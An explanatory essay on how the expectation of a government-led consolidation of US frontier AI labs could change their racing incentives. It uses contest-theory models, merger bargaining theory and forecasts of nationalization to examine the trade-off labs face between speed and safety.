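# Racing to become the national champion around which AI labs are merged

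## What it means to race for the lead role in a merger of AI labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models among the most capable in the world. In December 2026, the leading American labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI and Meta behind them. Drawing on several years of technical work at a frontier lab, jhallard writes in the 2026 essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the top rankings change within weeks, if not days. Some writers expect the US government to merge these companies into one for national security. If the labs' leaders expect this too, they have a reason to hurry beyond ordinary competition, because the lab that is ahead when the government chooses one to lead the merger may supply the merged body's managers, methods and culture.

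Suppose a country has three frontier labs, and everyone in the industry expects the government to merge them in a year. One lab will be the core. Its chief executive will run the merged body, its researchers will set the research plan, and its safety rules will bind everyone. Suppose also that shareholders in all three labs receive stock worth what they held before. Nobody then has a financial reason to care which lab becomes the core, but the labs' leaders still care a great deal, because the choice decides who keeps control. A chief executive who believes the government will pick the lab with the best model has a year to build it. Even one with no personal ambition has reason to race if they think the rival labs are careless about safety.

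Consolidation is the merging of several frontier labs into one body by law, government pressure or agreement. The surviving lab is the one whose organisation, leaders and methods form the core of that body. The selection rule is the criterion that determines which lab survives, such as technical lead, size, safety record or political trust. The control prize is the extra authority, money and influence over AI development that the surviving lab's leaders gain compared with the leaders of the absorbed labs.

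A national champion is a firm that a state favours and supports as its country's main competitor in an industry. Washington also uses the phrase more loosely. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, reported a Trump administration plan to name more than two dozen AI champions and help them sell abroad. Those firms can share the label without merging, but only one firm can be the champion in a consolidation.

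### Three routes to a merger

The government can order a merger through a new law or an emergency power. One possible basis is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, though presidents have mostly used it for heavy industry and medical supplies. If the government orders a merger, officials set the criteria for choosing the lead lab. They may not decide on the criteria until late or announce them, so the labs have to guess what they should be good at.

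In a voluntary merger under pressure, by contrast, the companies write the terms themselves. They negotiate because they fear the government will do something worse if they refuse. Each lab's bargaining position depends on its stand-alone value, meaning what it would be worth without the merger, so a lab that could thrive alone can hold out for the senior posts. So far, the American labs have cooperated but not merged. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported in September that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks.

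The third route is purchase, in which a strong lab buys weaker ones or hires away their best people until little remains. Cash matters most here, so a lab that spent its reserves pursuing the best model could end up being bought. The state might also be the buyer. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposed that the government take over the two companies if they fail financially and turn them into national labs under democratic control, however good their models are.

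### The argument and where it can fail

The claim that an expected merger makes labs race has four premises:

1. Lab leaders think a merger likely, and near enough to plan for.
2. They think the choice of surviving lab depends on technical lead.
3. They value control of the merged body, over and above the money.
4. They can still go faster than commercial rivalry already makes them go.

No lab is on record as racing for this reason, so each premise needs its own evidence. For this purpose, an extra push to get ahead is worth *m* × *s* × *d* × *C* to a lab's leaders, where *m* is the chance that a merger happens, *s* is the chance that technical lead decides who controls it, *d* is how much the push raises the lab's chance of being ahead, and *C* is the value they place on control. If any factor is zero, so is the product. If they put *m* and *s* at one in two each, and the push would raise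 their chance of being ahead from one in three to one in two, then *d* is one sixth and the push is worth one twenty-fourth of *C*, or about 4 percent.

The selection rule is probably the weakest part of the argument. jhallard sorts labs by two qualities, capability and willingness to do what the government asks, and assumes that no lab starts with both. In one of the essay's four possible outcomes, the government picks a willing lab that lags behind and gives it resources. In another, several labs compete to be the most workable partner for the state. Officials can see benchmark scores, audit trails and eagerness to accept terms, but they have trouble seeing what keeps a lab at the frontier, such as how quickly its researchers turn an idea into the next model. A lab that understood this would spend effort on compliance and good scores, and some of that effort would add nothing to real capability.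 If officials chose by safety record, a lab could even lose the lead role by racing recklessly.

The idea that people in these companies value control for its own sake has better support. According to jhallard, many core researchers at frontier labs are already rich enough to care more about mission and prestige than about another million dollars. Anthropic exists because senior OpenAI employees left over disagreements about safety, when the move looked like a financial mistake. These examples concern researchers and founders, so they don't show how much a current chief executive would give up to keep control. But they make it hard to believe that the leaders of an absorbed lab would be indifferent to losing control if they were fairly compensated.

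It is harder to judge whether the labs could go any faster, since they already race for customers and investors. A model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a sense of the scale. In it, a lab divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among customers, safety research and capability research. The baseline lab puts 50 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Returns to compute diminish, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

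Under Gan's formula for the arrival date, a lab could gain only a little time by shifting compute into research. Raising the research share from 50 to 60 percent would cut the 18 months to about 17. Moving the whole safety share into research would save about half a month. Even a lab that stopped serving customers and put 95 percent of its compute into research would need about 14.6 months. Gan assumed these inputs and did not measure them at any company, and a real lab could also speed up by buying more chips or spending less time on tests before a release. But where rivals swap places within weeks, a gain of one month could decide who leads on the day of the choice.

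### Before, during and after

An expected merger may speed progress in some periods and slow it in others. Before the core lab is chosen, labs compete for that role and, if the four premises hold, move faster than they otherwise would. During the merger, teams must combine their code and computers, managers learn who reports to whom, and some people leave. jhallard describes a lab under government coercion in which three or four senior people leave within a month, their teams need reorganising, and the distraction slows the whole company. After the merger, one organisation has all the labs' compute, which should help it, but the lack of a domestic rival may let it slow down.

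A rough calculation shows how a merger's effect can differ between periods. If three equal labs merge, the merged body has three times the compute of each lab, and on Gan's assumption about returns to compute it advances about 1.7 times as fast as one of them would alone. If the reorganisation stopped all progress for six months, the merged body would catch up with where a single lab would have been after about fourteen months, counted from the start of the merger, and would then move ahead. If the loss of competition also halved its pace, it would never catch up.

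Someone who measured only the year before the choice could therefore conclude that the prospect of a merger speeds up AI, while someone who measured from the day of the merger could conclude the opposite, and both measurements might be correct. Judging total progress requires adding up all three periods, and the length of each matters as much as the pace within it. If labs waited a long time for a merger that never came, the whole wait would belong to the racing period.

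### How likely consolidation is

Cheng and Katzke argued in detail in 2024 that the US government will control the labs without merging them. They called this process soft nationalization, in which government control over private labs grows through contracts, rules and emergency powers while the labs' ownership stays the same. They reasoned that the government wants a say over uses of AI that bear on national security, such as cyberwarfare, weapons and the flow of technology to rivals, and that it can get this without owning the labs. They listed thirteen sets of policy levers, including reports on large training runs, resident inspectors, government approval before a lab starts a big run, and seats on company boards.

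A full takeover, by contrast, would be expensive, and American policymakers would hesitate to end the private competition they tend to credit for the country's lead in AI. Several labs also belong to or are closely tied to companies worth more than a trillion dollars each. These companies have built their plans around the labs' models, so any attempt to separate a lab from them would meet fierce resistance in court and in Congress. Cheng and Katzke expected officials to try combinations of milder measures and keep total nationalization as a last resort. The most intrusive government project on their list is a unified national agency that would absorb the main AI programmes, so they regarded a merger as unlikely but not impossible. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also rejects the view that centralization is inevitable.

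Those who do expect a merger put more weight on how alarmed officials may become. One of them is the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 forecast a government project by 2027 or 2028. jhallard makes no such forecast but starts from a similar view of state power, that a government can rewrite the law when the stakes are high enough. On that view, the obstacles that Cheng and Katzke described would not deter a frightened government. The obstacles may also shrink over time. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart if they resign in protest, but if AI takes over most of the research and 15 executives oversee it, the lab will resemble the defence contractors that the state has managed for decades.

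Alarm alone does not lead to a merger, though. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, names four events that could push Washington towards harder control: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major advance that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Each would give officials a reason to take command of the labs, but only the shock from abroad gives them an obvious reason to pool the labs' chips and staff. In the other cases, the government could supervise each company separately, or seize one and leave the rest alone. Much of the writing on the subject fails to distinguish nationalization from consolidation.

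So far events have gone more the way Cheng and Katzke expected. The Cairo Review found that soft nationalization was already under way and formal nationalization was not close. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that in the same month President Trump showed interest in partial public ownership of the labs. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress at the start of December would set up a regulator with power to block dangerous models. Partial ownership and the power to block models are both forms of control that don't require the labs to merge.

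*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 report by the think tank IAPS, covers a workshop where six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy considered the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Assuming that it appears in the United States by 2035, they gave a 34 percent chance, on average, that a government-led project builds and acquires it. Their 90 percent intervals ran, on average, from 11 to 61 percent. They divided the 34 percent among a government-led consortium of labs (14), a single private contractor (9), a government lab (4), a company nationalized midway (4) and a company compelled by law (3).

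The 14 percent figure is the closest to a forecast of consolidation, but it is an imprecise one. It includes both full mergers and projects in which separate labs work under common direction. It excludes mergers that companies arrange without the government and any that come after the tenfold system exists. Four participants favoured the consortium because the government would not want to "pick a winner". That reluctance makes joint work more likely, but it weakens the motive to race, since the government may also be reluctant to name a surviving lab and the control prize is small in a consortium of equals.

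Other forecasts are less directly relevant. In *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 69 forecasters gave a 12 percent chance that the group would belong to a state-owned body. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) More recently, on 18 March 2026, traders on the betting exchange Kalshi gave a 37 percent chance that the government would take operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 (PredictMarketCap, 2026). That bet would pay out even if the government took over only one small project. Traders had also staked very little money. Octagon AI counted 419 contracts in the market, where the estimated chance moved between 34 and 43 percent that spring.

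None of these forecasts is about whether the leading labs will merge into one. If lab leaders took the workshop's 14 percent as their chance of a merger, the extra push in the earlier example would be worth a little over 1 percent of the control prize to them, down from 4. That could still motivate a lot of effort, since some of them may see the prize as control over the most important technology in history. But they would act on their own estimates, which could be well above or below the forecasters'.

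## What contest models say about the speed of development

How hard a lab pushes for the control prize depends on how much the effort costs and how much it improves the lab's chances of winning. Economists have studied such contests for decades, in patent races, promotions and sport. Their models show which merger terms would make AI labs hurry and which would let them slow down. The models can't forecast how many months a merger would save or lose, because nobody has measured the inputs.

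### Safety as the price of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then picks a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

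How far the teams cut safety depends on their enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The control prize would have much the same effect as enmity, because leaders who stand to lose all authority over AI in a merger have more to fear from a rival's success than leaders who would keep some.

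Suppose that no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. If a team trims its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the prize exists only if the AI is safe. On the other side, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n* where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. The two effects balance at

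*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With three teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. Halving the enmity would halve that chance. Removing one team would bring it down to 50 percent.

If every team can see every other team's capability, the leader needs only enough speed to make the runner-up give up. It then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the teams' enmity, meaning how much each minds a rival winning, so close races are more dangerous. With the same three teams, the chance of disaster averages 75 percent. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams are safer not knowing how they compare, and they recommended encouraging teams to merge. A merger could make the race safer once it is finished, because fewer teams would remain. Until then the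 number of teams is unchanged, and the prospect of losing control to a rival may increase enmity, which could make the race more dangerous.

The terms of the merger matter too. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added to this model a pledge by the winner to give part of its profits to good causes that the losers also value. Without the pledge, a leader that is 0.3 ahead, with an enmity of 0.8, has a safety level of 0.375. If the winner pledges half its profits, and the firms consider the donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster, enmity effectively falls to 0.5 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.6. Merger terms that gave the losing labs a share of the money or the authority should reduce the pressure to cut safety in the same way.

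In the model, a team that cuts safety overtakes its rivals, but the formulas do not include time, so they cannot show how much earlier the AI arrives.

### A race measured in months

Gan's model does have dates. Three labs race through what Gan calls the takeoff period, the stretch from automated machine-learning engineering to superhuman science that lasts 18 months in the baseline. Each lab chooses its research share once, and the share fixes its arrival date, *T*, in months. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a prize, which in Gan's paper is commercial leadership. For the first of three labs that chance is

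*p*₁ = exp(−κ*T*₁) / [exp(−κ*T*₁) + exp(−κ*T*₂) + exp(−κ*T*₃)],

where exp is the exponential function and κ (kappa) is the weight that the contest puts on being early. At κ = 0 the prize is a lottery. At a very high κ the first lab to arrive almost always wins. The baseline value is 0.075 a month, so a head start of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals would win 55 percent of the time, compared with one third if all three were level.

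The lab's payoff is

*U*₁ = exp(−*H*) × exp(−*rT*₁) × (Π*p*₁ + *B*).

Π is the value of the prize, and *B* is what each lab is worth whether or not it wins. Later rewards are discounted at a monthly rate, *r*, of 0.25 percent. *H* is the cumulative hazard of catastrophe from all the labs over the takeoff period, and exp(−*H*) is the probability that no catastrophe occurs. In the baseline, *H* is about 1.39, which means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

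A lab that speeds up therefore gains time and better odds but adds to a danger that all the labs share. Gan finds the balance by asking when a lab would accept one more month of delay. Let *N* be the number of labs, all of them level, and let *V* be the hazard that a month's delay would remove if the whole industry slowed down. Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the models already in use, and *V* is the net effect. The derivation then goes as follows:

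1. A lab that arrives a month earlier raises the industry's hazard by only *V*/*N*, because the other labs' development accounts for the rest. Its expected payoff falls by that proportion.
2. Getting its reward a month sooner raises the payoff by *r*.
3. The month also raises its chance of winning, by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by what the lab expects to receive, Π/*N* + *B*, gives a proportional gain of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here π is the prize share, the fraction of the industry's total final value that goes only to the winner: π = Π/(Π + *NB*).
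4. The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the two gains, so *V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying through by *N* gives

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the hurdle. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month would remove at least that much hazard. With three labs and a prize share of 0.50, *Nr* is 0.75 percent and the contest term is 7.5 percent, so the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, and a month's delay must lower *H* by at least 0.083. In the baseline, *V* rises with the research share, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

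If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, no lab could get ahead of another, and the industry would take into account all of the danger it creates. The hurdle would fall to *r*, or 0.25 percent. The labs would put only 0.06 percent of their compute into capability research but would still arrive after 69 months, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Each lab would by then have almost 3,000 times the compute it started with. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 6 percent.

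Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing labs would put half their compute into research. The speed of the race is therefore an input, while the 69 months are a result of the model. The model also shows how much competing for the prize matters when the danger is this high. If the labs still chose separately but a lottery decided which of them got the prize, they would put 0.33 percent of their compute into research and take 55 months.

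### What a merger would change

Gan does not model a merger, so what follows extends the paper and is not one of its findings. Suppose that lab leaders count control of the merged body as part of the prize, and that the total value of the industry is fixed at six units. The merger terms decide how the winner and the two losers divide that value. In the baseline, the winner gets four units and each loser gets one.

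| Prize share (π) | Winner receives | Each loser receives | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share (%) | Takeoff period (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.4 | 29.4 |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 8.3 | 50 | 18.0 |
| 0.75 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 95 | 14.6 |

If the merger moves value from the losers to the winner and raises the prize share to 0.75, the labs put the maximum into research, which is everything except the fixed 5 percent for safety, and the takeoff period shortens by 3.4 months. If the merger shares value more evenly and lowers the prize share to 0.25, the period lengthens by more than eleven months. Both results agree with Gan's calculations, which give research shares of 95 and 8.42 percent for these two prize shares and a takeoff period of 14.6 months for labs at the maximum. Gan's figure for the longer period, 29.4 months, comes from a case in which the contest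 is half as decisive. It applies here because the contest's decisiveness and the prize share affect the hurdle only through their product, κπ, so halving either one lowers the hurdle equally.

Terms that favour the winner would shorten the takeoff period by far less than equal sharing would lengthen it, because labs that already put half their compute into research have little left to move. But a merger would not have to be extreme to produce most of the acceleration. Gan's alternative fits imply that a prize share of about 0.55 would raise research to 75 percent of compute and cut the takeoff period to just under 16 months. At a share of about 0.41, research would fall to 25 percent and the period would last 22 months. A small error in the assumed prize share would therefore shift the answer by months, which is a reason to distrust any single figure.

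The prize share also depends on whose payoff is measured. It is low for a fairly compensated shareholder and high for a founder who cares mostly about control. Fair compensation would therefore slow the race only if the people who set the research budget think like shareholders.

The rule for selecting the champion affects κ, the strength of the link between speed and winning. Officials would put more weight on a head start than customers do if they chose the lab with the best model, and less if they chose by political trust. Only the product of κ and the prize share matters, so a weaker link can cancel a larger prize. If the prize share rose from 0.50 to 0.75 but κ fell by a third, neither the hurdle nor the labs' behavior would change.

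It would not help much either if one lab refused to compete for the lead role. Gan calculated that if a single lab slows to the common-rule share, its two rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent. By Gan's arrival formula, that would delay them by about two months. Gan likewise expects little effect on speed from the voluntary safety accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026, because it leaves each lab free to choose its pace.

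A more serious difficulty is that only the fear of catastrophe holds the labs back in Gan's model, because taking compute away from customers costs them nothing. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, discounting and the sharing of danger would lead the labs to put more than 50 percent of their compute into research even without a prize. A merger could then add little. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers put the median estimate of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. Lab leaders with similar views would need some other reason to hold back, such as lost revenue, before the control prize could make a large difference to their speed.

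The timing in Gan's model also doesn't fit a merger. Each lab chooses one research share and keeps it, so it can't speed up when a decision approaches or slow down when a rival falls behind. The prize rewards reaching a certain level of capability early, whereas a government choosing a lead lab would compare the labs on a particular day, whatever level they had reached.

### A choice on a fixed date

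A theory of office promotions fits that situation better. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) asked why a vice-president's salary may triple on promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not tripled that day. They suggested that the president's salary is a prize that makes everyone below work harder. In the simplest version, two workers compete. Each worker's output is the sum of skill, which requires investment, and luck. The one with the higher output receives *W*₁ and the other receives *W*₂, however narrow the margin.

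Each worker invests until the marginal cost of a little more skill equals the marginal benefit:

marginal cost = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(lead).

The first term on the right is the gap between the prizes. The second, *g*, is the chance (strictly, a probability density) that luck leaves the two contestants so close that a little more effort decides the outcome. The prizes affect effort only through the gap between them. Raising both by the same amount makes the contest more attractive to enter but gives nobody a reason to work harder.

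In a merger contest, a lab's output is its capability on the day the champion is chosen, measured in months of progress. The prize gap is the difference between leading the merged body and working under someone else. Suppose the difference in luck between two labs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months. If the labs are level, a lab that gains an extra month raises its chance of selection from 50 to 63 percent. If one lab leads by six months, an extra month raises the leader's chance from 97.7 to 99.0 percent, or the follower's from 2.3 to 4.8 percent. The incentive to make a small extra effort is then about 86 percent lower than in the even race, because the outcome is nearly settled. The reduction is the same for both labs because the bell curve is symmetric.

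The size of the cut depends on how much luck there is. In this example, three months is the standard deviation of the difference between the two labs' luck. If it were instead the standard deviation of each lab's own luck, the difference would vary more, and the same lead would reduce the incentive by about 63 percent. Luck also matters less as the date of the choice approaches, because there is less time for surprises, so a gap that looks small a year before may look hopeless a month before. Two evenly matched labs, by contrast, would have the most reason to speed up at the end. According to jhallard, American labs overtake one another within weeks, which puts them closer to the evenly matched case.

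A government that wanted both labs to keep working hard in a lopsided contest could enlarge the prize or help the weaker lab. In the example, the prize gap would have to be more than seven times as large to restore the effort of an even race. A handicap can restore it without a larger prize. Lazear and Rosen showed that crediting the weaker contestant with the whole difference in skill fully restores both contestants' incentives. An official could do the same by crediting the weaker lab with six months, but would risk appointing the worse lab.

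### Do trailing labs give up?

Economists call the loss of effort in a lopsided race the discouragement effect, and it appears in quite different models. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) covers a tug-of-war, in which two sides fight a series of battles until one is a set number of wins ahead. Once the gap is large enough, the trailing side stops trying and the leader easily wins the remaining battles. Total effort therefore stays below the value of the prize, even if the required margin is very large and the contest could last a very long time.

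Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, studied two players who bid for a prize in two stages. The higher total bid wins, but both players pay what they bid, just as a losing lab can't recover its research spending. In theory, if one player leads by 30 percent of the prize after the first stage, each player should stop bidding with a probability of 30 percent. In the experiment, small leads didn't discourage players, and larger ones discouraged them less than predicted. Players who had already spent more also tended to bid more in the second stage. An AI lab that has spent billions on its models might likewise keep spending after its chances of winning have faded.

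The experiment also bears on the claim by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race worse. Goel and colleagues varied how much players learned about each other's first bids, from the exact amounts to only their ranking, and found no significant difference in total bids. But the players could not sacrifice safety, so the result applies only to effort, not to danger.

Field evidence contradicts the theory's prediction about the leader. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, analysed 4,776 professional darts matches with more than 400 players. Darts suits the question because a player's score does not depend directly on the opponent's play, and the draw pairs strong and weak players partly at random. As the ability gap grew, the weaker player performed worse, as predicted, but the stronger player performed slightly better. Brox and Goller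 suggest that favourites may choke under the pressure of a close match or fear the regret of losing to a much weaker opponent.

The effect on the speed of AI depends on which labs ease off, because the leading lab sets the frontier. If AI labs behaved like darts players, a lopsided race would slow the labs behind but not the frontier. Darts is a weak guide to research budgets, however, because a player who throws well under less pressure has not decided to spend more, while a lab's leaders can deliberately move compute back to customers once they feel safe. Brox and Goller also found that favourites did worse when a strong opponent awaited them in the next round. A lab that expected to lead the merged body against a strong Chinese rival might similarly save some of its resources for later.

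### Fewer labs, and labs that watch each other

If only some of the labs merged, the remaining ones would still be racing. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two cuts the research share from 50 to 11 percent and lengthens the takeoff period to 27.7 months, while adding a fourth lab raises the research share to its upper limit. The calculation keeps each lab's compute the same however many labs there are, so it leaves out the extra compute a merged lab would have. The effect on research shares also depends on how much danger each lab adds. If an extra lab adds its own full amount of danger, the others may not speed up when it enters.

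In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, the industry shifts resources towards speed, and both the pace of development and the risk of disaster rise. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from the catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

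Consolidation can therefore improve matters in their model, but it has two opposing effects on speed. Having fewer rivals reduces the pressure to hurry. But a merged lab would have more resources, and more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. The effect of those resources on risk depends on the number of firms. Dziuda argued for limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

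A larger field is not worse in every model. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), by one of the same three economists, finds that the main danger comes from having a second competitor at all. Further competitors reduce recklessness, and the most reckless player determines how far everyone goes. In that model, merging four labs into two would not help and might do harm, whereas merging all of them would remove the problem. The difference between the models therefore matters less for a merger into a single national body than for a partial one. But foreign labs would remain, and none of these results shows what firms do while they wait for a merger they expect.

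Contest models also disagree about whether a shared danger slows a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which it does not. The risk appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the condition that sets the timing of deployment, and even the risk of a very large catastrophe does not deter anyone. In Gan's model, the danger does slow labs down, because each lab's own speed adds to it.

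In the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the outcome depends on how large the danger is. The paper appeared in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development to give safety research time to catch up. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, and can respond to each other. Safety improves at a constant rate, *g*, which is slower than the rate at which a firm's capability grows at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate, β.

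Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single rate, λ, and find two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and lasting restraint is not.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

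In one example, *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and λ, at 0.9, falls between them. Both firms would do better if both held back. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep the race going.

Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss mergers, but their thresholds suggest how a contest for the lead role might affect racing. A reward for being ahead makes a firm's own progress more valuable and a rival's progress more harmful, so it raises both α and β. If each rose by 0.5 in the example, the lower threshold would stay at 0.5 and the upper one would rise to 1.25. Restraint would still be possible wherever it was before, but racing could now persist at levels of danger that previously ruled it out, so the labs would depend more on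 trusting each other to hold back.

Secrecy would make that trust harder to maintain. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, a longer delay allowed a firm to build a larger lead before its rival could react. In the middle range of danger, restraint then lasts only if the delay is short enough. This seems to conflict with the advice of Armstrong and colleagues that teams should know less about each other, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to what they learn, while labs that watch each other for months can.

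A known merger date would bring the labs closer to that one-time choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back because each threatens to race forever if the other breaks the arrangement. That threat works only if there is time left to carry it out. In the last weeks before a government picks the surviving lab, a lab that sped up in secret would face almost no retaliation, and if it won, its rivals would become part of it.

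## How an expected merger changes what firms invest in

Contest models treat effort as a single quantity, but a lab that expects a merger also has to choose what to build. A new flagship model, the large general model that a lab's sales and reputation depend on, would earn money even if the merger fell through. Safety tools that work on every company's models might be worth little to a single lab but a great deal to the merged organization. Two labs that spend the same amount could therefore affect total progress differently, depending on what they build.

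### Spending for the negotiation

Suppose two labs negotiate a merger and split the gains equally. Each lab gets its own stand-alone value plus half of whatever the merger adds. If *M* is the value of the merged body, *S*₁ the lab's stand-alone value and *S*₂ its rival's, the lab receives

*S*₁ + ½(*M* − *S*₁ − *S*₂) = ½(*M* + *S*₁ − *S*₂).

A lab therefore gains as much from raising its stand-alone value as from raising the merged value by the same amount, although the first only changes how the labs divide the total. The figures below, in billions of dollars, are invented to illustrate this.

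| | Flagship training run | Shared safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 10 |
| Added to the lab's stand-alone value | 16 | 4 |
| Added to the merged body's value | 8 | 14 |
| Lab's gain if the merger happens | 12 | 9 |

The training run is worth less to the merged body than to the lab because the rival is training a similar model and the merged body needs only one. The lab makes a profit of 2 on the run, while the merged body loses 2 because it gains only 8 for a cost of 10. The lab would lose 1 on the safety work, even though the merged body would gain 4 after costs.

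If both labs choose their training runs, and each run adds 8 to the merged value, each lab ends up 2 worse off than if neither had trained a model. But a lab that held back alone would end up 4 worse off, because its rival would negotiate from a stronger position. Each lab would gain 4 if both did their part of the safety work, but either could gain 5 by leaving it to the other, so neither does it.

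The prospect of a merger weakens a lab's incentive to spend on a flagship model. The run would be worth 16 to the lab that paid for it if the labs expected to stay independent, but only 12 if they expected to merge. An expected merger also raises the value of the safety work from 4 to 9, which is still less than it costs. Bargaining moves each lab's choice halfway towards what would be best for the merged body.

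Bargaining alone can speed up the race only if a lab gains from weakening its rival. If the training run also reduced the rival's stand-alone value by 10 by winning its customers, the lab would gain 17 in the merger, compared with 16 if it stayed independent. Hiring away a rival's best researchers could improve a lab's position in the same way, even if they did no better work there.

The equal split is a convenient assumption, and real negotiations can go much worse. In a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts consider two people who each demand part of a dollar and get nothing if their demands add up to more than a dollar. Any division can be an equilibrium, and so can the outcome in which both demand the whole dollar and get nothing. Rational bargainers may therefore waste none, some or all of the gains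 as they compete for a larger share.

A third lab changes how the gains from merging are split. If a buyer can deal with either of two suppliers, the suppliers undercut each other and the buyer gets nearly all the gains from the deal. A leading lab that needed to merge with only one of two trailing labs would be in the buyer's position. The trailing labs could then expect almost none of the gains, so they would have little reason to spend money on improving the merged lab.

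Fear of a bad bargain can also keep firms from investing in anything that only one partner can use. Milgrom and Roberts cite Fisher Body, a General Motors (GM) supplier that refused in the 1920s to build plants next to GM's. According to the economists Klein, Crawford and Alchian, Fisher feared that GM would use Fisher's dependence to force down prices. A lab that adapted its training software to a rival's chips before the two had agreed on terms would take a similar risk.

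### Buying others to avoid being bought

Managers can also protect themselves by making their companies too big to buy. *Eat or Be Eaten* (Gorton, Kahl and Rosen, 2009) proposed a theory of mergers in which managers want to keep their companies independent because they lose authority, or their jobs, in a takeover. The expectation of a wave of sensible mergers can then set off an earlier wave of wasteful ones, as managers buy other companies to make their own bigger.

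The simplest version of the model, in their 2006 working paper, has three firms and two dates. Each manager owns a fraction α of their firm and gets a private benefit, *w*, at each date when the firm is independent. At the first date, managers learn that a change in technology or regulation may make mergers with the largest firm profitable at the second date. The change has a probability ρ (rho) of less than one half. If it happens, either of the smaller firms is worth twice as much inside the largest one. If it doesn't, any acquired firm is worth nothing. Firms can buy only smaller firms, but the middle firm would outgrow the largest by buying the smallest.

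If nobody acts early and the change comes, the largest firm buys the middle one. The middle firm's manager can prevent this by buying the smallest firm at the first date, although the purchase loses money on average. The manager does so if

*w* > ½α*C*₂ + α[(1 − ρ)/ρ]*C*₃,

where *C*₂ and *C*₃ are the values of the middle and smallest firms. The first term on the right is the manager's share of the takeover premium that the firm gives up. The second reflects the manager's share of the loss if the change never comes.

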